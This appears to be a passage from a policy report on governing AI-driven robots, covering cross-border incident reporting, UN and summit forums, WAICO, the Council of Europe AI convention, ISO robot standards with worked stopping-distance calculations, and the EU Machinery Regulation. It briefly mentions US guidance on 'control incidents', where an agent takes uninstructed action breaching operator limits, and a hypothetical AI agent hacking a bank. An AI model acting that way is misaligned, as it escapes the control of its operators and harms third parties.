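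Singapore has asked major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI agreed to alert affected organisations once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to know at once. He supports common international standards, with each government setting its own deadline. A rule could satisfy both groups by requiring a short warning within days of the first credible sign, then a full report once the company finishes investigating.

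### If a robot had injured someone

If a robot in an Australian warehouse, running a model from an American laboratory, had put a worker in hospital on the same June morning, the delay would have been hours rather than 83 days. People at the warehouse would have known within minutes. The work health and safety laws that apply in most of Australia would have required the business to notify the workplace regulator immediately and keep the site undisturbed for an inspector. In the United States, federal rules give employers eight hours to report a death at work and 24 hours to report a hospital admission.

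But the warehouse would have had to report the accident, not the laboratory abroad, whose logs might hold the evidence about why the arm moved. Preserving the site would not preserve the software, because the laboratory could replace the model before anyone copied the old version. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must keep. For robots, the same rule should cover the model version, camera images and motor commands from the minutes before an accident.

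Warning other countries would be harder. The closest thing to an international alarm for dangerous machines is the OECD's public portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. It contains recalls that government authorities have notified or issued, so the warning comes only after someone has decided that a product needs a recall. The OECD's consumer product safety group developed the portal, which would suit household humanoids better than industrial robots that only businesses buy. If three manufacturers used the same faulty AI model, a recall of one robot would also not automatically alert the owners of the other two robots.

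The new American guidance on AI incidents would not fill this gap. Hoefer explains that three US agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. The guidance is voluntary and concerns the training and evaluation of advanced agents. If a robot gripped too hard and crushed someone's hand while doing its assigned job, the accident would fall outside the definition, however severe the injury. The actions of a hijacked robot would also fall outside it, because the agencies exclude actions that an adversary directs.

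The agencies do define near misses, which matter more for robots than injury statistics alone suggest. A fault that makes an arm swing too fast may occur many times before the arm hits anyone. GovAI wants the law to require developers to report near misses, and suggests trialling "safe harbours" that would give companies some legal protection for candid early reports. Hoefer describes the problem this protection would address, which is that a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew. But too much protection could make it harder for an injured worker to prove a claim.

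*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting in nine other dangerous industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. For robots, a threshold seems necessary, because an authority that received a report of every emergency stop would soon start ignoring them. Injuries and failures to stop on command are good candidates for mandatory reporting, and firms could report less serious events voluntarily.

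A workplace regulator that received such a report would still need a way to reach its counterparts abroad. The simplest addition would be an agreement to forward reports of any robot injury involving a general AI model, including the model version, to authorities in other countries where the model is in use. The OECD's form could carry that information. Regulators would need legal permission to share it and a list of where the model is running, which most of them lack.

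## Getting governments to commit: UN talks, summits, new organisations and one treaty

Regulators could send each other reports of robot injuries only if their governments agreed to it, and governments have many forums where they could make that commitment. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But nearly all these forums can only discuss or recommend. One treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, would bind states to rules about the technology itself, but it had no ratifications as of August 2026.

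The table covers membership, object clause and power to bind.

| Forum | Who takes part | Object clause | Are robots inside it? | Can it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members may attend | AI governance, especially for development and closing digital divides | Yes, as a use of AI | No |
| AI summit series | Governments and firms the host invites | Whatever the host puts on the agenda | If the host includes them | No |
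| OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD members and some others, not China | AI systems that may influence "physical or virtual environments" | Yes | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics | UNESCO's members; the US is leaving | Ethics of AI, including AI in "robotic systems" | Yes, by name | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Civilian AI | Yes, if civilian | No listed power over firms |
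| Bridgetown framework | Undecided | AI risks; no text yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Principles for AI security | Depends on how signatories apply them | No |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | AI incidents | If a robot accident counts as an incident | No duty announced |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the US, the UK and the EU, not China | AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Yes, if they meet that test and are not for defence | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify |

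The forums differ much less in the information they can demand and the consequences of a breach. None has a stated power to make a company hand over its logs or open its factory to inspection. The convention would require governments to report on their own conduct. A government that ignores a recommendation or a summit promise risks little more than criticism.

### The UN Dialogue and the summits

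The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the Scientific Panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives its purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned. The four themes of the programme were AI's opportunities and implications, access and capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. A government worried about robots could raise them under either of the last two themes without any change to the mandate. Accredited companies and civil society groups may also take part.

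The Dialogue can't turn those discussions into law. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Their doubts are more credible because both officials have professional reasons to promise more.

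The Dialogue has at least brought more countries into the discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to the Berliner Zeitung. However, their attendance does not mean that they will have a say in decisions.

In the same week, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but neither the US nor the Chinese government. According to Stokel-Walker, the commission is meant to expand access and build trust, and has no power to make rules. Civil society groups complained that they had no seat on it.

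The Security Council is the UN body whose decisions all member states must carry out. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Robots would fall within that responsibility only if they threatened international peace, which ordinary injuries would not do. Either the United States or China could also veto any resolution.

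The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, followed by Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. The early summits concentrated on safety, but the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had seven pillars, including human capital and access for social empowerment (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so nobody is responsible for checking at each summit what governments promised at the last. Governments can also decline to sign a summit's declaration, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025.

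### Two recommendations that already cover robots

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. This definition clearly covers a robot arm run by a vision-language-action model. The 2024 revision also calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm, which for a robot would mean at least a way for someone to stop it.

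UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation mentions robotic systems and social robotics, along with the sensors and actuators they depend on. It asks states to hold human-robot interactions to the same values as other uses of AI, and to protect vulnerable people in them. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

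Both texts give someone drafting a mandate wording that governments have already accepted, though neither sets a speed limit for a robot arm or names an authority to enforce one. The OECD's phrase about physical environments is probably the safest to copy, because it avoids the disputed term "embodied AI" and is already in the Council of Europe's treaty.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

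Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU's member states were not among the 29. Nine more states signed later.

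Magliveras analyses the agreement article by article. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among members
- building capacity
- aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- promoting joint research and open-source development
- promoting global governance in step with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

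The clauses he describes do not mention robots, but a civilian robot run by AI already falls within WAICO's mandate. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, may set up subsidiary bodies as it sees fit, so it could create a working group on robot standards without an amendment. WAICO has not announced a programme on robots. China is already pursuing the subject elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU opened a focus group on embodied AI in July 2026, with Chinese leadership and Hangzhou as its next host city.

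If every effort to reach consensus fails, WAICO's Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. Magliveras gives 13, which is less than two-thirds of 20. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could therefore start with three members, two of whom would form a quorum, and that one vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. His broader concern is sound, since three members would be too few for a world organisation.

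China ratified the agreement first, in November 2026, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报). Russia's government accepted it later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two. The agreement needs a third ratification.

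WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A robot maker could therefore help fund a body that aligns robot standards. The safeguard is the Council's vote, but the governments voting may want the money. A stricter mandate would bar gifts from firms whose products the body deals with.

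Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles. But none of the functions he lists clearly gives it the power to legislate, and none lets it inspect anything. For now it looks more like a development and standards body than a regulator.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe may join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel as well as Britain and the EU. Each signatory must also ratify the convention before its duties become binding on that signatory.

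The convention is almost certainly not in force. Magliveras wrote that, as of 24 August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, three months must pass, and it then enters into force on the first day of the next month. If his count was right, the convention could be in force in December 2026 only if five signatories ratified it in the last week of August. A fifth ratification in September would have delayed it until January 2027.

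The convention uses nearly the same definition of an AI system as the OECD, including the words about physical environments, so it covers robots. But its duties apply only to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and they differ according to who uses the system.

States must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, a state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen, and may change its declaration at any time. This choice presumably made it easier for governments with few rules for private AI developers to sign.

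A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The table shows what this would mean for robots if the convention were in force.

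| Use of the robot | What the state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Police patrol a station with a four-legged robot | Apply the convention in full |
| A security firm does the same job for the city | Apply the convention in full, since the firm acts for a public authority |
| A warehouse uses a humanoid to move boxes | Address the risks to human rights, by a method the state chooses |
| An intelligence service watches a suspected spy with a robot | Nothing under the convention if the state relies on national security |
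| An army uses a robot in combat | Nothing under the convention |
| A laboratory tests an unreleased robot among its own staff | Nothing, unless the tests could interfere with human rights |

The convention would be most useful for the police robot. People affected by the robot's decisions would have a right to effective remedies, and the state would have to assess the robot's risks before and during use. The convention would do little about accidents involving the warehouse humanoid. A serious injury can raise questions about the right to life or to physical integrity, but the convention has no rules on how fast an arm may move or who must approve an update. Inspectors would have to find those rules in product and workplace law.

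Enforcement would rest mostly with governments. Each must set up or name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine a state or question a robot maker.

### The calls from Bridgetown and Paris

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had explained beforehand in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the organisers did not want uniform global regulation. They wanted national approaches to have common features:

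- a shared understanding of emerging risks, and common terms for them
- evaluations that countries can compare
- openness about serious incidents and near misses
- stronger national capacity to test AI
- safeguards that work across borders and that outsiders can verify

Guterres asked governments to turn this into a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. It is less clear how much he expects them to do, and by when. He asked states to "begin discussions" on it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, and they could satisfy that request with a single meeting. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that he asked them to develop the framework within the next year.

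No object clause exists yet, so there is still time to influence whether it covers robots. Gill's view of the risks would favour including them. He told Goldberg that risks can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not only from frontier models made in a few American and Chinese laboratories. A framework written around deployment would cover a small, specialised model that drives a dangerous machine, which a framework limited to frontier models could miss.

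The summit's other result, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Participants proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, which would help a country test chatbots more than robots.

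France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message to Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they get access to markets. If the signatories acted on that, the principles would have more force than most UN declarations, because a company that refused would lose sales. Each government would have to write the condition into its own law, and could then apply it to imported robots as well as AI services, much as Liu would tie reporting on robots to market access.

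### What Washington, Beijing and smaller states want

The US government accepts talks about AI but not an international authority over it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official US text quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Speaking there a year earlier, he also rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

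Two days after the 2026 speech, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

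This channel could matter more for robots than its narrow scope suggests. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and several American companies develop models to run robots. If an American model caused an accident that injured a worker in a Chinese factory, the worker and the developer would be under different governments. The two governments could agree to treat such accidents as AI incidents without creating an organisation, which would avoid the American objection. Other countries using the same model would learn of an accident only if one of the two governments chose to tell them.

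China's case for a new organisation starts with the countries left out of existing efforts. Economic Daily argues that governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented, and seriously under-represents developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The complaint about representation is fair, as the 111 newcomers in Geneva suggest. But it doesn't follow that WAICO is the remedy, since, as Magliveras points out, one state devised it and has so far carried it out alone. WAICO also adds to the fragmentation that Economic Daily criticises, because neither the US nor the EU is part of it.

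Smaller states have concerns that neither power fully shares. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that small countries often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off-switch. She wants the right to switch a system off to be a condition of buying it, the Berliner Zeitung reports.

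This is a practical demand for a robot fleet. Someone standing next to a machine can usually press a stop button, but a government that wanted to halt every robot running a faulty model would need a remote command, which an attacker might learn to send too. Barbados also has little bargaining power as a customer. If the Caribbean states wrote the same clause into their purchasing rules, suppliers would have more reason to accept it.

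A right to switch machines off does little for a government that doesn't know when to exercise it. Mediafax cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Some countries respond by joining every initiative open to them. Kenya belongs to the international network of testing institutes, signed the WAICO agreement, and supported a call by Finland and Norway for a new global institution. This gives it a voice in rival camps but spreads its few specialists across all of them.

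### How failure appears

These efforts seldom fail openly. Participants agree on a declaration and praise it, but it is weak because of what they left out.

Governments did not negotiate a text at the Bridgetown meeting. The hosts issued the closing statement themselves as a political appeal, so no government accepted a duty by attending. Gill listed three occasions in 2027 for turning the ideas into practice: the Dialogue in New York in May, the Swiss summit in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The Manchester summit falls after the one-year deadline that Guterres gave governments, and they will probably miss it if no draft is ready for New York. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

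Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, with a target of about 3 billion dollars in initial pledges, but according to the Berliner Zeitung, the closing statement names no donors.

The effect of major powers' absence is harder to judge. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing to the Bridgetown framework. Without the two countries' commitment, the framework would be nearly useless for frontier models, since they have most of the leading developers. Rules about robots would be less affected, because a group of countries with large markets could make compliance a condition of sale. But without China, the group could not learn about faults that first appear in Chinese factories.

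Signatures can also make a treaty look more successful than it is. The Council of Europe convention has a detailed text and the United States has signed it, yet nearly two years after it opened for signature, nobody had ratified it. WAICO, by contrast, needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so reaching that point will prove very little.

### Whether to negotiate or to enforce

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are negotiating about the wrong thing. He was responding to the Finnish and Norwegian call, but his objection applies to every forum in this section. According to cash.ch, he believes people are losing control over the companies that make AI, not over the technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while those companies carried on undisturbed. He argues that the EU and the US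 could act now by enforcing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. In his view, the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

The convention's slow progress supports his claim about timing, but his claim about penalties is less certain. Heavy fines give a company a reason to prevent incidents, but also to keep quiet about those nobody else has noticed.

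Gill gave the main reply in his remarks to Goldberg. He agrees that national action is essential, but says that AI's risks cross borders and that countries differ widely in their capacity to assess and manage them. Spielkamp's remedy works best for governments with power over the developers, which is why he addresses it to Brussels and Washington. Barbados, for example, can't easily prosecute an executive in California. Enforcement also depends on finding out what happened. Whatever its laws, Australia could not have acted against OpenAI over the Medicare breach in July, because it learned of the breach only in September.

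Enforcing existing law and negotiating internationally compete mainly for officials' time. For robots, enforcement should take priority at first, because product and workplace law in most countries already covers machines that injure people. International talks should then concentrate on what no single country can arrange alone, such as forwarding injury reports between countries, which can begin before there is a global framework.

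## Setting safety requirements for robots: technical standards and EU law

Product law usually sets an aim, such as protecting people from moving parts, and leaves numerical limits, such as how fast a robot arm may move, to technical standards. The most detailed international rules for robots therefore come from engineers on ISO and IEC committees.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO works across most industries, while IEC handles electrical and electronic technology. Each country has one member in ISO, such as BSI for Britain or DIN for Germany. An ISO committee called TC 299 deals with robots. It starts a project if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them offer experts. The text then goes through five stages:

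1. Working draft: a group of experts writes the first text.
2. Committee draft: the countries on the committee comment, and the experts revise the text.
3. Enquiry draft: all of ISO's national members may vote.
4. Final draft: members vote again, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes.
5. Publication.

An enquiry draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single country therefore can't block a standard, although it could block a treaty text at a conference that decides by consensus.

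Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes how the working group on robots that balance themselves drafts safety standards. Novanta, a component supplier, belongs to the group. Manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording for several days at a time, and smaller groups settle open questions between meetings. They know far more about robots than most ministries do, but their employers have an interest in rules that their own products already meet.

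### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A national law can make an ISO standard compulsory by naming it. China's government issues some national standards as mandatory and others as recommended, so a foreign robot maker has to check which kind each standard is.

The EU's approach is less direct. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that fits a particular law. The standard they adopt in response is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Most manufacturers prefer to use the standard, though they may use another method if they prove that it is good enough.

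World trade law extends the reach of international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes compulsory product rules must use relevant international standards as a basis, including those that are about to be completed. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting human safety. If a national rule pursues such an aim and follows the standard, other members must presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

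An ISO standard for humanoids could therefore shape the law in countries whose engineers did not help write it. Anyone who wants international rules on robots soon would probably do better to start with TC 299 than with a new treaty.

### The robot standards, and where humanoids fit

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The first part covers the robot and the second covers its installation in a workplace. ISO 13482 covers service robots, which work outside industry and medicine, and its current edition dates from 2014. Members finished voting on a draft revision in November 2024, but iTeh Standards' *Robotics* still listed it as unpublished in April 2026.

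In its case for a new standard, BSI explained why existing ones do not fully cover a walking humanoid in a factory. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not deal with industrial workplaces.

| Standard | Object clause | Status | A walking humanoid in a factory |
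|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published | Risks from walking not covered |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excluded |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition, under revision | Outside the scope |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Covered |

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO's stage codes, it finished one step of the working-draft stage on 21 June 2025 and was at stage 30.20 a year later, meaning the committee had begun consulting on its draft. The vote of all national members was still to come, so the standard will almost certainly not be ready when the EU's new machinery law starts to apply in January 2027. DIN records a parallel project, begun on 9 January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard. The Commission would still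 have to cite that standard before it could give a presumption of conformity.

The draft's object clause covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. The draft applies only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes, medical robots in hospitals, military robots or road vehicles, which have their own approval system.

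The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control, which may matter more than it seems. Developers often steer humanoids remotely to collect training data, so the same robot could move in and out of the standard's scope within a day, even though it would be just as heavy if it fell. The draft doesn't cover the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid either, although this is the kind of work people would most like robots to do.

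A second part will deal with installing these robots in a workplace. ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. These could reduce the gaps, but the draft excludes industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers.

### How far a person must stay from a robot arm

A factory can let people work near an industrial robot without a fence if sensors watch the gap and the robot stops before anyone reaches it. Engineers calculate the smallest safe gap with a formula that ISO published in a 2016 specification and carried over into ISO 10218 in 2025:

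Protective separation distance = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example below assumes that the arm moves toward a person at 1 metre per second, that the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and that the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. These values, and the allowances in the last three rows, are plausible but do not describe a particular robot.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
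|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped, at the usual assumption of 1.6 metres per second | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking steadily | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand could reach past the sensor's edge unnoticed | Assumed | 0.85 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 |
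| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.86 |

If a new version of the model makes the arm move at 2 metres per second, the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop with the same brakes and travels 0.6 metres before it does. The person can walk 1.12 metres in the meantime. The protective distance rises to 2.89 metres, so a scanner set for the old distance would trigger the stop when the person is more than a metre too close.

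The formula does not include the AI model. A sensor detects the person and a separate safety controller stops the arm, whatever movement the model has chosen. Engineers therefore don't have to understand the model, as long as the controller also keeps the arm below the speed they used in the calculation. This is a great advantage of older robot safety methods, and regulators should be reluctant to give it up.

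### Why the calculation fails for a robot on legs

The formula assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped. That is nearly always true of an arm bolted to the floor, but not of a humanoid, which falls over if it loses power.

A standing humanoid 1.7 metres tall can be modelled roughly as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet. If it is leaning by five degrees when the power goes off, it takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor, and a person could walk toward it in that time. Its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second.

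With the same reaction time and allowances as before, the protective distance becomes:

1.6 × (0.1 + 1.2) + 1.7 + 0.97 = 4.75 metres

Even standing still, this robot needs two and a half times as much space as the moving arm. A real humanoid bends at the joints and would fall differently, so a designer would have to measure the actual distance. But few factories could keep everyone nearly five metres away from a robot they bought to work among people.

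The obvious alternative is to keep the power on while the robot kneels or sits down, then cut it. IEC's standard on the electrical equipment of machines already allows this kind of controlled stop. A four-legged robot could do the same more easily because it has less far to fall. However, the software that keeps the robot upright then becomes part of the safety system and has to work when something else has gone wrong.

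It is hard to prove that a neural network meets ISO's rules for safety controls, which often require a dangerous failure to occur less than once in a million hours. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of an ordinary circuit from the known failure rates of its components, but a neural network has no such components. Showing the required rate by testing alone, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a failure, which is about 340 robots working day and night for a year.

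### Standards for AI models and standards for machines

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, deals with terminology, risk management, data quality and the testing of AI systems, among other subjects. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Liu notes that the standard doesn't make deployments visible to the public. A robot maker could comply with it and still sell a robot that stops too slowly, because it applies to the company's procedures.

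The closest link between the two fields is a 2024 technical report from SC 42, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers how to use AI inside a safety function and how to use conventional safety devices to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. But a technical report contains no requirements, and this one applies to machines in general. SC 42 has been working on specifications that would go further. No published standard appears to set a test that covers a robot's model, updates and body together.

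ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ISO 10218. ASTM is an American-based standards organisation and Enterprise Singapore is a government agency. They write that the 2025 revision still mainly addresses static, pre-programmed robots and does not account for vision-language-action models that continue to learn after deployment. Their list of missing standards came from a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives:

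- Data governance: who may use what a robot records in a space that several companies share?
- AI safety and reliability: how can anyone tell that a robot is still safe after its model changes?
- Workplace safety: how should a robot signal its next move, and how can supervisors avoid trusting it too much?
- Interoperability: how can robots from different makers share corridors, lifts and doors?
- Certification: how can a buyer compare robots, or know that behaviour learned in simulation will work in a real building?

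Some of these problems are more urgent for governments than others. When robots from different makers blocked each other in the corridors of a Singapore hospital, it was a nuisance that buyers can fix through their contracts. Governments have more reason to act on updates that make a robot arm less safe, because a buyer can't easily discover them. The list reflects what companies see as obstacles to selling and using robots, and trade unions might have put workplace safety first. ASTM also has something to gain from new standards, and it launched a committee on AI in manufacturing the same month. The white paper names no study to support its most striking figure, a fall in accuracy from 95 percent in the laboratory to 60 percent in the field.

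Its proposals are more persuasive. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore recommend certifying a robot for a particular setting, such as a hospital ward, and repeating the checks over its life. They also want an independent safety monitor outside the neural network. In a robot arm, the monitor is the separate controller in the distance calculation. A humanoid's monitor would also need a way to lower the robot gently to the ground.

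China is developing its own standards at the same time. Its industry ministry formed a technical committee for humanoids and embodied intelligence in late 2025, then published the six-area standards plan in February 2026. According to the white paper, national standards now cover several stages of a humanoid's life cycle. China also leads an ISO project on datasets for humanoid robots, ISO/WD 26264-1. Liu describes the February plan as a framework of priorities, so it does not by itself specify how far a robot must stay from a worker. If China turns its national standards into ISO proposals before other countries have any, its choices may become the starting point for international standards.

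### The EU Machinery Regulation

The main EU law on robot safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions.

Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must design it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in an annex to the law, carry out a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark. Importers must check that a foreign manufacturer has done so, which helps the EU enforce its requirements on robots from China and the United States. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must immediately inform the authorities in the countries where it sold the machine.

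Authorities can demand a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. No UN body can demand this. But the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't fit that description. An inspector could probably get the code that loads a model but might have to argue for access to its weights.

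The object clause defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application", but a general-purpose robot has no single application. An authority would presumably accept a list of intended tasks, but a maker could try to sell the robot as "partly completed machinery", which cannot perform a specific application by itself. The company that set the robot up for a particular task would then have to carry out the conformity assessment for the finished machine.

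The regulation also excludes:

- weapons, and machines specially designed for military or police purposes
- machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories
- road vehicles within the EU's vehicle-approval law
- household appliances that fall within EU laws on electrical or radio equipment

A robot vacuum cleaner is a household appliance. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework is one too. If it is, the laws on electrical and radio equipment would apply instead of the Machinery Regulation, although legislators did not write those laws with a 60-kilogram machine that uses stairs in mind.

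### Safety functions that learn

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another covers machines with such systems built in.

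A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. If a robot used a learning system to recognise people and stop the arm, an outside body would have to assess that system. If a conventional scanner stopped the arm, the maker could assess the robot without an outside body, even if an advanced model chose the robot's movements. This division makes sense as long as the conventional device can protect people. Learned software that keeps a humanoid from falling would also seem to perform a safety function.

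The word "self-evolving" is open to dispute. It clearly covers a system that continues to learn in the factory. A maker might argue that it doesn't cover a model whose training ended before the sale, even if the maker replaces that model every month. But a monthly replacement could change how the robot behaves around workers as much as continuous learning would. The Commission should settle this in guidance before January 2027.

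### How the 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Until July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come under both that act and the machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, largely removes this overlap, which Perlo and colleagues had criticised. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the AI Act's product list had delayed agreement on the regulation.

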